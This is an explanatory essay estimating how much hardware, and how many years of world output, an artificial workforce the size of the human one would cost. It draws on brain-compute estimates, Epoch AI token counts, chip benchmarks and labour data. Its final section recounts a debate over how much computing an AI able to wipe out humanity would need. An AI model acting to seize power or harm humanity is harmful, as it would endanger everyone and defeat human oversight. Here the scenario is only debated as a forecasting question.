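# What it would cost to build and run an artificial workforce as large as the human one

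## The question and the quantities it needs

If machines could do all the work people do, how many would the world need, and how would their cost compare with what the world produces in a year? The total cost is the number of machines times the price of each. Both figures are hard to estimate, because estimates of the hardware that would stand in for one person differ enormously, and because "stand in for" can mean several things.

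One claim worth testing is that the last portion of such a workforce, such as the last half or tenth to be built, could cost several years of world output. If so, machines might be able to do any human job long before the world could afford enough of them to do all the work, because an economy needs billions of workers and each artificial one needs hardware.

### What counts as one artificial worker

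The machines are AI models running on specialised chips in data centres. Training a model sets the many numbers inside it, and running the trained model is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word, and each token requires a certain amount of arithmetic. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of them it can do each second. How much work a chip can do therefore depends on how fast it produces tokens and how many tokens the job takes.

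Training a large model costs a great deal, but the developer pays for it once and can then run as many copies as there are chips to hold them. The hardware needed for inference grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies working, so inference determines what a very large workforce would cost.

A human-equivalent system is an AI system that does the work one person does in the same time. Estimates can match a person's computation or working hours. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, matched computation, counting a system as one person if its hardware does as many operations per second as a human brain, according to a given estimate of the brain's computation. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from the chip supply and matched hours. Their unit is an agent, defined as one continuously running session of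 a model like those used in today's coding assistants. A session can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works 40, so it can supply the hours of 4.2 employees. This ratio of 168 to 40 is the hours factor. One full-time equivalent is 40 hours of work a week, whether a person or an AI system does the work.

Employers pay for finished work, so they need a match in output, which neither measure quite provides. A session that runs all night without making progress adds as many hours as one of the same length that finishes the job. Li and Bye acknowledge that they compare only working hours, and they note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of the work varies. Output is also the hardest of these to measure, since a system may do a month of programming in an afternoon and then fail at something a new clerk could do. Any figure for "human-equivalents"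 is therefore of little use unless its author says which match it uses.

From here on, an artificial worker is one human-equivalent system running at one time. The fleet is all of an economy's artificial workers and the hardware that runs them. The build cost covers that hardware, meaning the chips, the buildings that house them and the power supply. It does not cover bodies. A model that can plan a plumbing repair still needs something with hands to carry it out, so for physical jobs the build cost is only part of the total cost.

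### Ability is not the same as capacity

A person who learns a trade already has the brain needed to practise it, but every copy of a trained model needs chips to run on. So even if one machine can do a job, there may not be enough hardware for machines to do all jobs of that kind. This is easy to overlook because copying the software costs almost nothing. Grace's essay is a good corrective, even though its numbers are ten years old.

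Grace asked what would happen if somebody learned how to run a human mind on a computer and then gained control of every computer on Earth. The world's hardware in 2016 could perform perhaps 200 exaFLOP/s, or 2 × 10^20 operations per second, and possibly several times that. Published estimates of the brain's computing power spanned twelve orders of magnitude, according to Grace, with a median of 10^18 FLOP/s. At that median, the world's hardware could run 200 minds, or over a thousand with a more generous count of the world's computers. Employing that many people would take about a few hundred million dollars a year in wages, and Grace remarked that a company like Facebook could already hire on that scale.

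On the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, the world's computers could have run between 7 and 50 million minds, still under 1 per cent of the human population. All of them together could have run only one fifty-thousandth of a single mind on the highest estimate. Every case assumes that the ability to run a mind has arrived, yet the workforce would still be almost entirely human immediately afterwards.

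Grace offered these figures as rough projections ("I strongly favor sketchy projections over none"), and the supply side of the calculation is now badly out of date. Her essay's default assumption was that the world's hardware would grow by 25 per cent a year, and at that rate the most plausible lines on its chart did not reach the world's population within fifty years. Li and Bye now estimate that the chips produced over about two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of sessions of the most capable models, or billions of sessions of cheaper ones. The two results can't be compared directly, because a session is not equivalent to a brain. But hardware is plainly no longer so scarce that the question is idle. The remaining question is how much more hardware a complete fleet would need, and what it would cost.

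### A price paid once, an income earned every year

The fleet is a stock. Somebody buys it and then has it, at least until it wears out. World output is a flow: so many dollars' worth of goods and services this year, and a fresh lot next year. Dividing a stock by a flow gives a number of years:

**years of world output = number of artificial workers × build cost of each ÷ world output**

House prices work the same way. A family that earns $80,000 a year and buys a $320,000 house has spent four years' income, but nobody expects it to clear the debt in four years, because it has other expenses. Likewise, "three years of world output" measures the size of the cost, not how long the work would take. Finishing in three years would require the whole world economy to make nothing but data centres.

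How long the fleet takes to build also depends on the share of output that the world can spare. Suppose the fleet costs three years of output and output stays level. An economy that sets aside a tenth of its output each year needs 30 years to pay for it, and one that sets aside a quarter needs 12. Chips do not last 30 years, so the slower economy would have to replace its first artificial workers well before it had bought the last. Replacement is part of the running cost, the yearly bill for worn-out hardware, electricity and capital, which can be compared directly with yearly output.

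The spare share is also smaller than it looks. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the sum of the value that all producers add to the things they buy in, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products. It includes no deduction for depreciation, according to the notes to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). Part of every year's output goes on mending roads and replacing old machines, and a world that spent that part on chips would be letting its other assets run down.

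Counting in dollars also hides limits on how many chips can be made. Much of world output consists of things like rent, rice and haircuts, and the resources behind them can't be turned into chip factories just by spending money. Li and Bye based their forecast on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, because they regard its supply as the bottleneck on production. They add that data centre construction could delay when the chips come into use. The formula therefore shows what a fleet would cost at a given price, but not whether anyone could buy billions of units at that price.

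### World output

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps the standard tables of world output, in two versions. One converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other converts at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the fact that the same haircut costs far less in Nairobi than in New York. These are the totals in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of April, where the years from 2026 on are projections:

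| Year | At market exchange rates | At purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $118.2 trillion | $210.3 trillion |
| 2026 | $126.3 trillion | $222.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $131.9 trillion | $234.9 trillion |
| 2031 | $158.4 trillion | $284.7 trillion |

The World Bank's figure for 2025, available on FRED, is $118.35 trillion, nearly the same as the IMF's. The IMF released a newer forecast in October with its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking of countries that uses this forecast, puts the 2026 total just above $128 trillion at market rates.

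The choice of column makes a large difference. World output is about three quarters larger at purchasing power parity than at market exchange rates, so any fleet costs about 43 per cent less in years of output. Market exchange rates come closer to what the world could actually pay, because chips trade internationally at much the same price everywhere. They overstate the burden somewhat, since part of the build cost is local construction work, which is cheaper in poorer countries. The World Bank, in a note that Our World in Data reproduces, recommends purchasing power parity for comparing the output of economies and the material well-being of their people, and it is surely right for that purpose.

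The calculations from here on therefore use market rates and a round $120 trillion, which is close to the figure for the last complete year. Using $128 trillion instead would shorten every answer by about 6 per cent, which is negligible when hardware estimates differ by factors of thousands or more.

### People in work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, projects 186 million unemployed people in 2026, an unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent, as Lennon (2026) reported for the UN's news service. Dividing 186 million by 4.9 per cent gives a labour force of about 3.8 billion, and subtracting the unemployed leaves 3.61 billion people in work. Because the 4.9 per cent is rounded, the number in work could be anywhere from about 3.57 to 3.65 billion.

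A second estimate of the global workforce gives nearly the same number. The ILO expects 2.1 billion people to hold informal jobs in 2026, according to eTrade for all, and the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts informal workers at 57.7 per cent of the global workforce that year. Together, these figures imply a workforce of 3.64 billion, so 3.6 billion is a safe baseline.

The workforce figure counts people, whether they work a few hours a week or sixty. It leaves out everyone who cooks, cleans and looks after relatives without pay, and GDP mostly leaves out that work too.

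World output of $120 trillion divided among 3.6 billion working people is about $33,000 each. If the world needed one artificial worker for each human one, building the fleet at $33,000 per worker would therefore cost one year of world output. At $100,000 per worker it would cost three years of output, and at $10,000 less than four months. If each artificial worker could do the work of 4.2 people by running around the clock, the fleet would cost one year of output at $140,000 per worker.

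The same arithmetic gives the cost per worker that the claim about the last portion requires. If the last half of a one-for-one fleet is to cost three years of output, each of its 1.8 billion artificial workers must cost $200,000. If the last tenth is to cost that much, each must cost $1 million.

Averages hide large differences between workers. The ILO counts nearly 300 million workers, about one in twelve, who live in extreme poverty on less than $3 a day, or at most $1,100 a year. The formula assigns the same cost to replacing one of them as to replacing a surgeon, and it is hard to see who would pay $33,000, let alone $200,000, to replace a worker that poor. A fleet with one artificial worker for every human worker is a measure of size, and not necessarily something anyone would choose to buy.

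### Labour's share of income

Output per worker is higher than pay per worker because part of a country's income goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. The rest, labour's share, goes to people for their work. This share matters because a buyer of artificial workers saves only the pay of the people they replace.

One half is a good enough estimate of labour's share of world income, though it is less certain than the other two numbers. Statisticians have to estimate how much of the income of hundreds of millions of self-employed people comes from work and how much from capital, such as a street vendor's cart and stock. The share is also slowly falling. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports that an ILO official, Mr. Kapsos, attributed the fall to slower growth in labour income, which rose by 53 per cent over the period the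 agency studied, five percentage points less than productivity.

If the labour share is one half, labour income is $60 trillion a year, or about $16,700 for each person in work. A share of 45 per cent would make it $15,000 per person, and 55 per cent about $18,300. An artificial worker that costs $33,000 to build therefore costs about two years of average pay, excluding the electricity to run it.

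## How much computing one artificial worker needs

Researchers have estimated how much computing one artificial worker needs in two ways. Some estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain. Others count the tokens a language model processes to do a person's daily work. With hours counted the same way in both methods, the central estimates differ by a factor of about 20, and the uncertainty within each method is larger than that.

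### Starting from the brain

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, studied this question in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts and summarised his findings in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task the brain can do, given the right software. This is easier than finding the minimum. Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks will certainly be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

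Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals passing between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, connected at 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. A neuron signals by firing an electrical spike, which travels to its synapses with other neurons. Carlsmith thought the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to compute the effect of each arrival gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this gives the same range. Carlsmith judged that learning would probably fit within that range too, and that the brain's other signals, many of them slower or less precise, would add little.

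The functional method estimates the brain's computing needs by finding a program that does a similar job to one part of the brain, then scaling up that program's computation to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. The retina does more than detect edges and motion, however, and neural networks that predict its actual output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

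Carlsmith applied the same approach to the visual cortex. A program that classifies ten images a second, about the human rate, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that fully human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which is itself 1 to 10 per cent of the brain. On these assumptions, which Carlsmith rightly called "very made-up", matching the whole brain would take between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

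His other two methods are looser. The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This would be a firm upper limit if the brain computed by ordinary FLOP, which it may not. Still, several experts told Carlsmith that the brain's real needs are far below that figure. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith mentions two such comparisons, neither of which he had vetted. One, with an NVIDIA V100 chip, suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other, with supercomputers, suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

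Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he saw an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

### Why the brain estimates disagree

The median Grace used is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. It comes from published estimates that range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

Some of the difference comes from the firing rate. Several of the older estimates that Carlsmith reviewed assumed 10 spikes per neuron per second, and others 100 or more. Replacing his rate of 0.1 to 1 with 100 raises the estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000, even if every other input stays the same.

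The level of detail matters even more. A model that counts spikes needs far less arithmetic than one that simulates the chemistry inside each cell, and one published estimate for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules reaches 10^43 FLOP/s. Nobody thinks an artificial worker needs that much. But neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure what a neuron does with its inputs in a living, behaving animal, so they can't show which details a model may leave out. Scaling up one neural-network model of a single neuron's behaviour could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. However, neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the reasons for an estimate below his range stronger than those for one above it.

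Carlsmith's 10^15 is a better central figure than the median of published estimates. The median counts every estimate equally, including those based on firing rates that now look much too high. Carlsmith's figure is also a judgement, but he made it after comparing the inputs.

### The case for a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that much less computing would be enough. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, the top consumer graphics card of the time, could run a system as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This assumes that somebody has found the right algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a less demanding standard of human parity, and Byrnes thought that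 estimate was at least 3,000 times too high.

He gets there by reducing Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. He lowers the top of the range for spike arrivals from 10^15 to 10^14 a second and allows one FLOP for each, so the brain needs at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He then divides that by perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

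Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted an exact imitation struggled to run it on a computer a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations had worked well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. This is a good reason to expect some saving, but it doesn't establish how large the saving would be, and Byrnes says he offers the factor of 100 without justification.

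The brain's knowledge also has to fit in the card's memory. He argues that the brain's synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, once compressed as far as possible. That is 12.5 gigabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Ordinary AI chips are badly suited to the arithmetic in Byrnes's estimate. Most neurons in the brain are silent at any moment, and his estimate includes only the spikes that occur. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed by multiplying large, full blocks of numbers. If a block is mostly zeros, the chip must either multiply the zeros too or search memory for the few entries that matter. A program that updated 10^14 synapses a hundred times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^16 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, a hundred times Byrnes's ceiling. If it fetched only the active synapses, at one byte each, it would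 have to read 10^13 to 10^14 bytes a second from scattered places in memory. An RTX 4090 reads about 10^12 bytes a second even when they are stored in order.

If Byrnes is right about compression, most of this problem goes away, because a program with 100 billion bits of content doesn't need to go through 10^14 synapses one by one. But the low figure then depends on an algorithm quite unlike the brain's wiring, so he can't use the brain to estimate the savings.

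The human brain may be the wrong yardstick for a job, because a machine that checks invoices does not also need to smell smoke or recognise relatives. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that a program can play chess much better than any human while using less computing than an insect's brain. Christiano thought that AI systems no more sophisticated than a crow could do a significant part of people's intellectual work, and that nobody knew how much more sophisticated they would have to be to do science.

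### Starting from the work

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI used the second approach to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its inference hardware, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch worked out the supply of tokens twice. From press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a standard unit, and that about 44 per cent of this, or 480,000 H100s, ran models for users. It assumed that these chips achieve 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, which gave around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, probably used 50 to 300 billion of its parameters (the numbers set during training) for each token, at two FLOP per parameter. Each token therefore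 took 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch based its other estimate on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and Epoch added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. This is at least plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or more than 30 trillion a day.

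Epoch then estimated how many tokens correspond to a person's working day. It used an estimated thinking speed of 380 words a minute, because counting only the words people say or write would miss most of their thinking. Over eight hours this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. But a token from GPT-5 need not be equivalent to a token of human thought, so Epoch also used data from METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long people take to do the same ones. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which makes 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

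| How tokens are matched to a day's work | Tokens per worker per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Combined median | about 2.7 million | 7 million |

Epoch's median is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range and far below the figure from thinking speed, so it depends heavily on software tasks. Other kinds of work could give quite different numbers. For example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think in while translating it.

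The calculation also counts every token as work, although many went on homework, recipes and chat. The 7 million is best read as a measure of capacity, roughly how many people's work the hardware could do if employers used all of it, and only for tasks that GPT-5 could manage.

### The same hardware, counted both ways

A brain that needs 10^15 FLOP/s and runs for all 86,400 seconds of a day uses 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by that gives about 116,000 workers. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it "around 500× smaller" than its own estimate. The 500 looks like a mistake, because Epoch's median estimate of 7 million workers is only about 60 times larger than 116,000. A 500-fold gap would require the token method to give 50 or 60 million workers, which is closer to the result from thinking speed alone than to Epoch's published median.

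Even a factor of 60 overstates the disagreement, because Epoch's digital worker works eight hours a day, while this calculation assumes the brain runs for 24. A brain that ran for only eight hours would use 2.88 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The hardware could then run 347,000 of them, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 20.

Epoch's figure of 7 million eight-hour days of work every 24 hours means that, at human speed, about 2.3 million artificial workers are running at any one time, each covering three shifts. Multiplying the 7 million by the hours factor of 4.2 would therefore count the night shifts twice. The only remaining adjustment is for weekends, because the chips work seven days a week and an employee works five. That turns 7 million digital workers into about 10 million full-time equivalents.

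Dividing Epoch's 10^25 FLOP a day by 2.3 million gives about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each artificial worker, about half of Byrnes's ceiling and well inside Carlsmith's range. On Epoch's figures an H100 equivalent delivers about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, so each estimate also converts into a number of chips:

| Estimate | FLOP/s per artificial worker | H100 equivalents per artificial worker |
|---|---|---|
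| Epoch AI, median | 5 × 10^13 | 0.2 |
| Byrnes, ceiling | 10^14 | 0.4 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 4 |
| Carlsmith, top of mechanistic range | 10^17 | 400 |
| Grace, median of published estimates | 10^18 | 4,000 |
| Grace, highest published estimate | 10^25 | 40 billion |

Any of the estimates in the first four rows could be right, and they differ by a factor of 2,000. Few people would now defend the estimate in the last row, under which all of OpenAI's inference hardware would take a day to run one mind for one second.

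Part of the gap between Epoch's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from what each counted. Carlsmith's budget has to cover any mental task, including learning new ones on the job, as people do. Epoch counted only the tasks GPT-5 could already do, and GPT-5's parameters stay fixed while it works. The rest of the gap may come from chips sitting idle. If a brain-like program could somehow keep the same hardware fully busy, the hardware would deliver 3 to 20 times as many FLOP, which would shrink the 20-fold gap to between 6-fold and nothing.

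### Memory and the links between chips

Chips run so far below their peak because reading from memory often takes longer than arithmetic during inference. To write one token, a chip has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second, slightly less than an H100 can, could read a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters 60 times a second. It would therefore write 60 tokens a second, which takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s of arithmetic. An H100's peak for 8-bit numbers is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

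Operators recover much of this by serving many requests together, since one pass through the parameters can then produce a token for each request. But each request also has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chip must hold and read separately. The record is small for a short chat, but when an agent has spent an hour reading a large program, it is long enough that a few such records can fill a chip's memory.

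Large models also have to be split across several chips, which exchange intermediate results for every token. Jung (2025) says in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* that at large scale this traffic often takes up most of the running time. Jung works for Panmnesia, a company that develops links between chips, and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the problem is real. The memory and bandwidth that agents need for each unit of arithmetic also vary substantially with the model and the task, such as chatting or operating a computer, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026).

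Epoch has since changed how it measures chips for this reason. Its Inference Performance Index, introduced in November (Jason Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026), takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The unit is one GB300, a newer NVIDIA chip. It has 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, but about 25 times the capacity for agents' work as measured by the index (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026). Faster communication between chips explains some of that difference. GB300s in connected groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the modelled capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, although both chips use the same generation of silicon.

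The choice of measure can change the estimated hardware per artificial worker tenfold, so pricing a fleet of new chips by FLOP/s alone could be wrong by that much. Epoch's 2025 figures imply about five artificial workers per H100 equivalent. Scaling by arithmetic speed gives 12 per GB300, while scaling by the index gives about 120. Both GB300 figures are approximate because Epoch's total had already converted a mixture of chips into H100 equivalents. The choice of measure also affects estimates of growth. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year.

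The index models how chips should perform, while AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests them directly. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and measures how many the system can run at once while each still gets its tokens fast enough. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a 41-fold difference. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so arithmetic speed explains little of this. These are a seller's figures for its own products at one chosen speed target, so I would not read much into the difference between 25 and 41, but both are far above 2.5.

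The number of workers a chip can run also depends on how fast each one has to work. Nexithon Technologies gives results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system wrote about 48,900 tokens a second, or 31.9 per request. With five requests, each got 160.9 tokens a second, but the total dropped to 804. Epoch's median worker gets through 2.7 million tokens in an eight-hour day, or about 94 a second. A worker would need almost 24 hours to write that many at the slower rate and under five hours at the faster one. Tokens from different models aren't strictly comparable, but in general an employer who can wait overnight for the work can run many more workers on the same chips.

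Better use of memory can raise output without new AI chips. WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one machine with eight B300 chips, for eight hours at a time. When they added shared storage for the sessions' earlier text, the machine produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Without that storage, 60 per cent of its input processing was reprocessing earlier text.

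The brain estimates have the same weakness. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory and bandwidth to use all its FLOP/s, and he warned that matching the brain takes more than arithmetic.

### Quality, reliability and tasks beyond the system

Neither method measures the quality of the work. The brain method assumes software that performs as well as a person. The token method counts the tokens GPT-5 used on tasks within its abilities and treats the result as a day's work.

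Failed attempts also use tokens. If a system succeeds half the time and checking its work is free, each finished job takes two attempts on average, so the hardware supports half as many workers. Checking usually costs something, though. In a job of 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going right, only 36 per cent of attempts are free of errors, and a person or another model has to find the mistakes in the rest.

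Models far newer than GPT-5 still fall short on quality. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Each of the six can write 2.7 million tokens, so it would still count as a digital worker if tokens were the only measure.

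More computing can fix some of these failures, but not all. It lets a model check its answer or try again, though hard tasks may take a great deal of it. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that people could do many tasks that AI systems could not, however much inference computing the systems used. For such tasks, adding chips can't produce an artificial worker, so employers still have to hire people.

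## How many artificial workers an economy would need

The simplest estimate is 3.6 billion artificial workers, one for every working person and each working the same hours as a person. Today's paid work would probably need fewer, because machines aren't limited to human hours.

### Working around the clock

Dividing 3.6 billion by the hours factor of 4.2 gives about 860 million artificial workers, all running non-stop.

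Records of how people spend their time give nearly the same number. *The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) combined time-use surveys and employment statistics from over 140 countries to describe an average day for all 8 billion people, including children and the retired. Work takes up 158 minutes of that day, or 11 per cent, which is equivalent to about 880 million people working non-stop. The two estimates are not fully independent, because most of the paper's employment data came from the ILO, which is also the source of the 3.6 billion figure. But the paper does support the assumption of a 40-hour week, because 158 minutes a day across the whole population equals a 41-hour week for the world's labour force.

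The working week may be somewhat longer than that. Fajzel and Galbraith (2026), in *Global time use for human-Earth system interactions*, estimate that about 40 per cent of people are employed and that work averages 2.6 hours a day across the whole population. That comes to about 45 hours a week for each employed person. Replacing 3.6 billion people who work that long would take about 975 million artificial workers.

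Dividing by 4.2 also assumes that the work can happen at any hour. This is mostly true for software, because a model that processes invoices for Manila during the day can process them for Madrid at night. But a robot in a restaurant kitchen has no work when the restaurant is closed. Suppose half the world's work had to be done on site during a 40-hour week, by machines that sat idle the rest of the time. The economy would need 1.8 billion machines for that half and 430 million for the other, or 2.2 billion in all.

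### Breaks

People don't work for all of their paid hours. *Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016) analysed 35,548 diaries in which American employees recorded what they did on a working day between 2003 and 2012. The employees spent nearly 7 per cent of their time at the workplace, or 34 minutes a day, on something other than work, about half of it eating. A third reported no such time, while the rest averaged about 50 minutes. A fleet that worked the whole time could therefore be 7 per cent smaller, at 800 million.

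The real share could be larger, since people may not admit to every break, and a shop assistant waiting for customers would probably describe that as work. It could also differ a lot outside the United States, and the study left out the self-employed, who include many of the world's farmers and street vendors. Machines also stop for repairs and updates. Seven per cent is small compared with these uncertainties, so 860 million is accurate enough for the calculations that follow.

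### Speed

The number of artificial workers an economy needs doesn't depend on how fast each system works, because a system that does two people's work in the same time counts as two artificial workers. Faster systems reduce the number of sessions needed to supply those workers.

Jacob Cannell, who founded the computing marketplace vast.ai, estimates that a person thinks at roughly 9 tokens a second, or about 256,000 in an eight-hour day, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Under heavy load, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system generated about 32 tokens a second per request, three and a half times Cannell's estimate for a person. At 32 tokens a second each, 240 million sessions could produce as many tokens as 860 million people do by thinking.

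By Epoch's median estimate of 94 tokens a second, however, such a session works at only a third of human speed, and the fleet would need 2.5 billion sessions. On the same hardware, a session can be faster or slower than a person, depending on how many tokens the job takes. It is therefore safer to count artificial workers and include speed only in the estimate of how much hardware each one needs, because including it in both would count it twice.

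Speed also helps less when a job has to wait for something else. A model can plan a building in minutes, but the concrete still takes days to set.

### Desk work and work that needs a body

Fajzel and colleagues sorted working time by what the work is for. Dividing 860 million artificial workers in the same proportions gives a rough picture of what the fleet would do:

| Type of work | Minutes per person per day | Artificial workers |
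|---|---|---|
| Growing and collecting food | 44 | 240 million |
| Trade, finance, law and government | 37 | 200 million |
| Making and repairing goods | 22 | 120 million |
| Construction | 13 | 70 million |
| Moving goods and people | 9 | 50 million |
| Processing and preparing food | 8 | 40 million |
| Education and research | 7 | 40 million |
| Extracting materials and supplying energy | 5 | 30 million |
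| Cleaning, care, health, entertainment and the rest | 12 | 65 million |

Trade, finance, law, government, education and research are the closest match to desk work. They take up 44 minutes, or 28 per cent of working time, and would occupy 240 million artificial workers.

The figure of 240 million could be too high, because trade includes physical work such as stacking shelves in shops and market stalls. It could also be too low, because Fajzel and colleagues classified work by what the employer produces, so an accountant at a car factory counts as making goods. If half of trade, finance, law and government were physical, and education and research were the only other desk work, desk work would need 140 million artificial workers. If all 44 minutes of trade, finance, law and government were desk work, along with a quarter of everything else, it would need 390 million. Nobody appears to have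 measured the split between desk and physical work for the whole world, so 240 million is only a rough middle figure.

The other 620 million or so would need bodies as well as chips. Bodies are harder to share, because an idle robot's chips can be used for someone else's work while its body stays where it is. If each robot worked only 40 hours a week, the world would need 2.6 billion of them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed how soon such numbers might be possible. Cotra, a researcher at METR, believed that manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and asked whether one could extrapolate once production of good ones was doubling every year. If manufacturers started at 10,000 a year and doubled production annually, they would pass a total of 620 million in the sixteenth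 year, assuming none of the robots wore out. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The two are close on this timing, but they disagree much more about when the prototype will exist and how often it will break.

Ordinary machinery could also shrink the fleet. People in poor countries spend on average more than an hour a day growing and collecting food, while people in rich countries spend less than five minutes. Fajzel and colleagues attribute the difference largely to labour-saving technology. If the whole world farmed as rich countries do, about 39 of the 158 minutes would disappear and the fleet would fall to about 650 million. This is a little optimistic, because rich countries import some of their food. Still, it makes little sense to plan for 240 million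 artificial farm workers if tractors could do most of their work.

### Ten billion brains or ten million

All these counts assume that machines would need about as many hours as people do to run the same economy. A 2023 disagreement in the comments under Cannell's essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggests two very different starting points. The essay argued against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that a rapidly self-improving AI would probably wipe out humanity.

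One reader asked why an AI's power consumption should matter when humanity generates so much power. Cannell replied that if a system capable of killing humanity needed as much computing as 10 billion human brains, the chips and electricity for it would be out of reach in the near term. He allowed that 10 billion might seem too high, but he was comparing the system with a whole civilisation, including its people, computers and AI systems.

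Another commenter answered that this was "at least 5 OOMs too much", meaning at least 100,000 times too high. The commenter thought that simulating 10 million people would probably be enough, and that a machine could manage with far less if it avoided the waste in how people coordinate across a global economy. Dividing the original number by 100,000 would leave 100,000 brains, so 10 million was the cautious figure. Cannell said that whether economies are really that inefficient was a deeper disagreement, beyond the scope of his essay.

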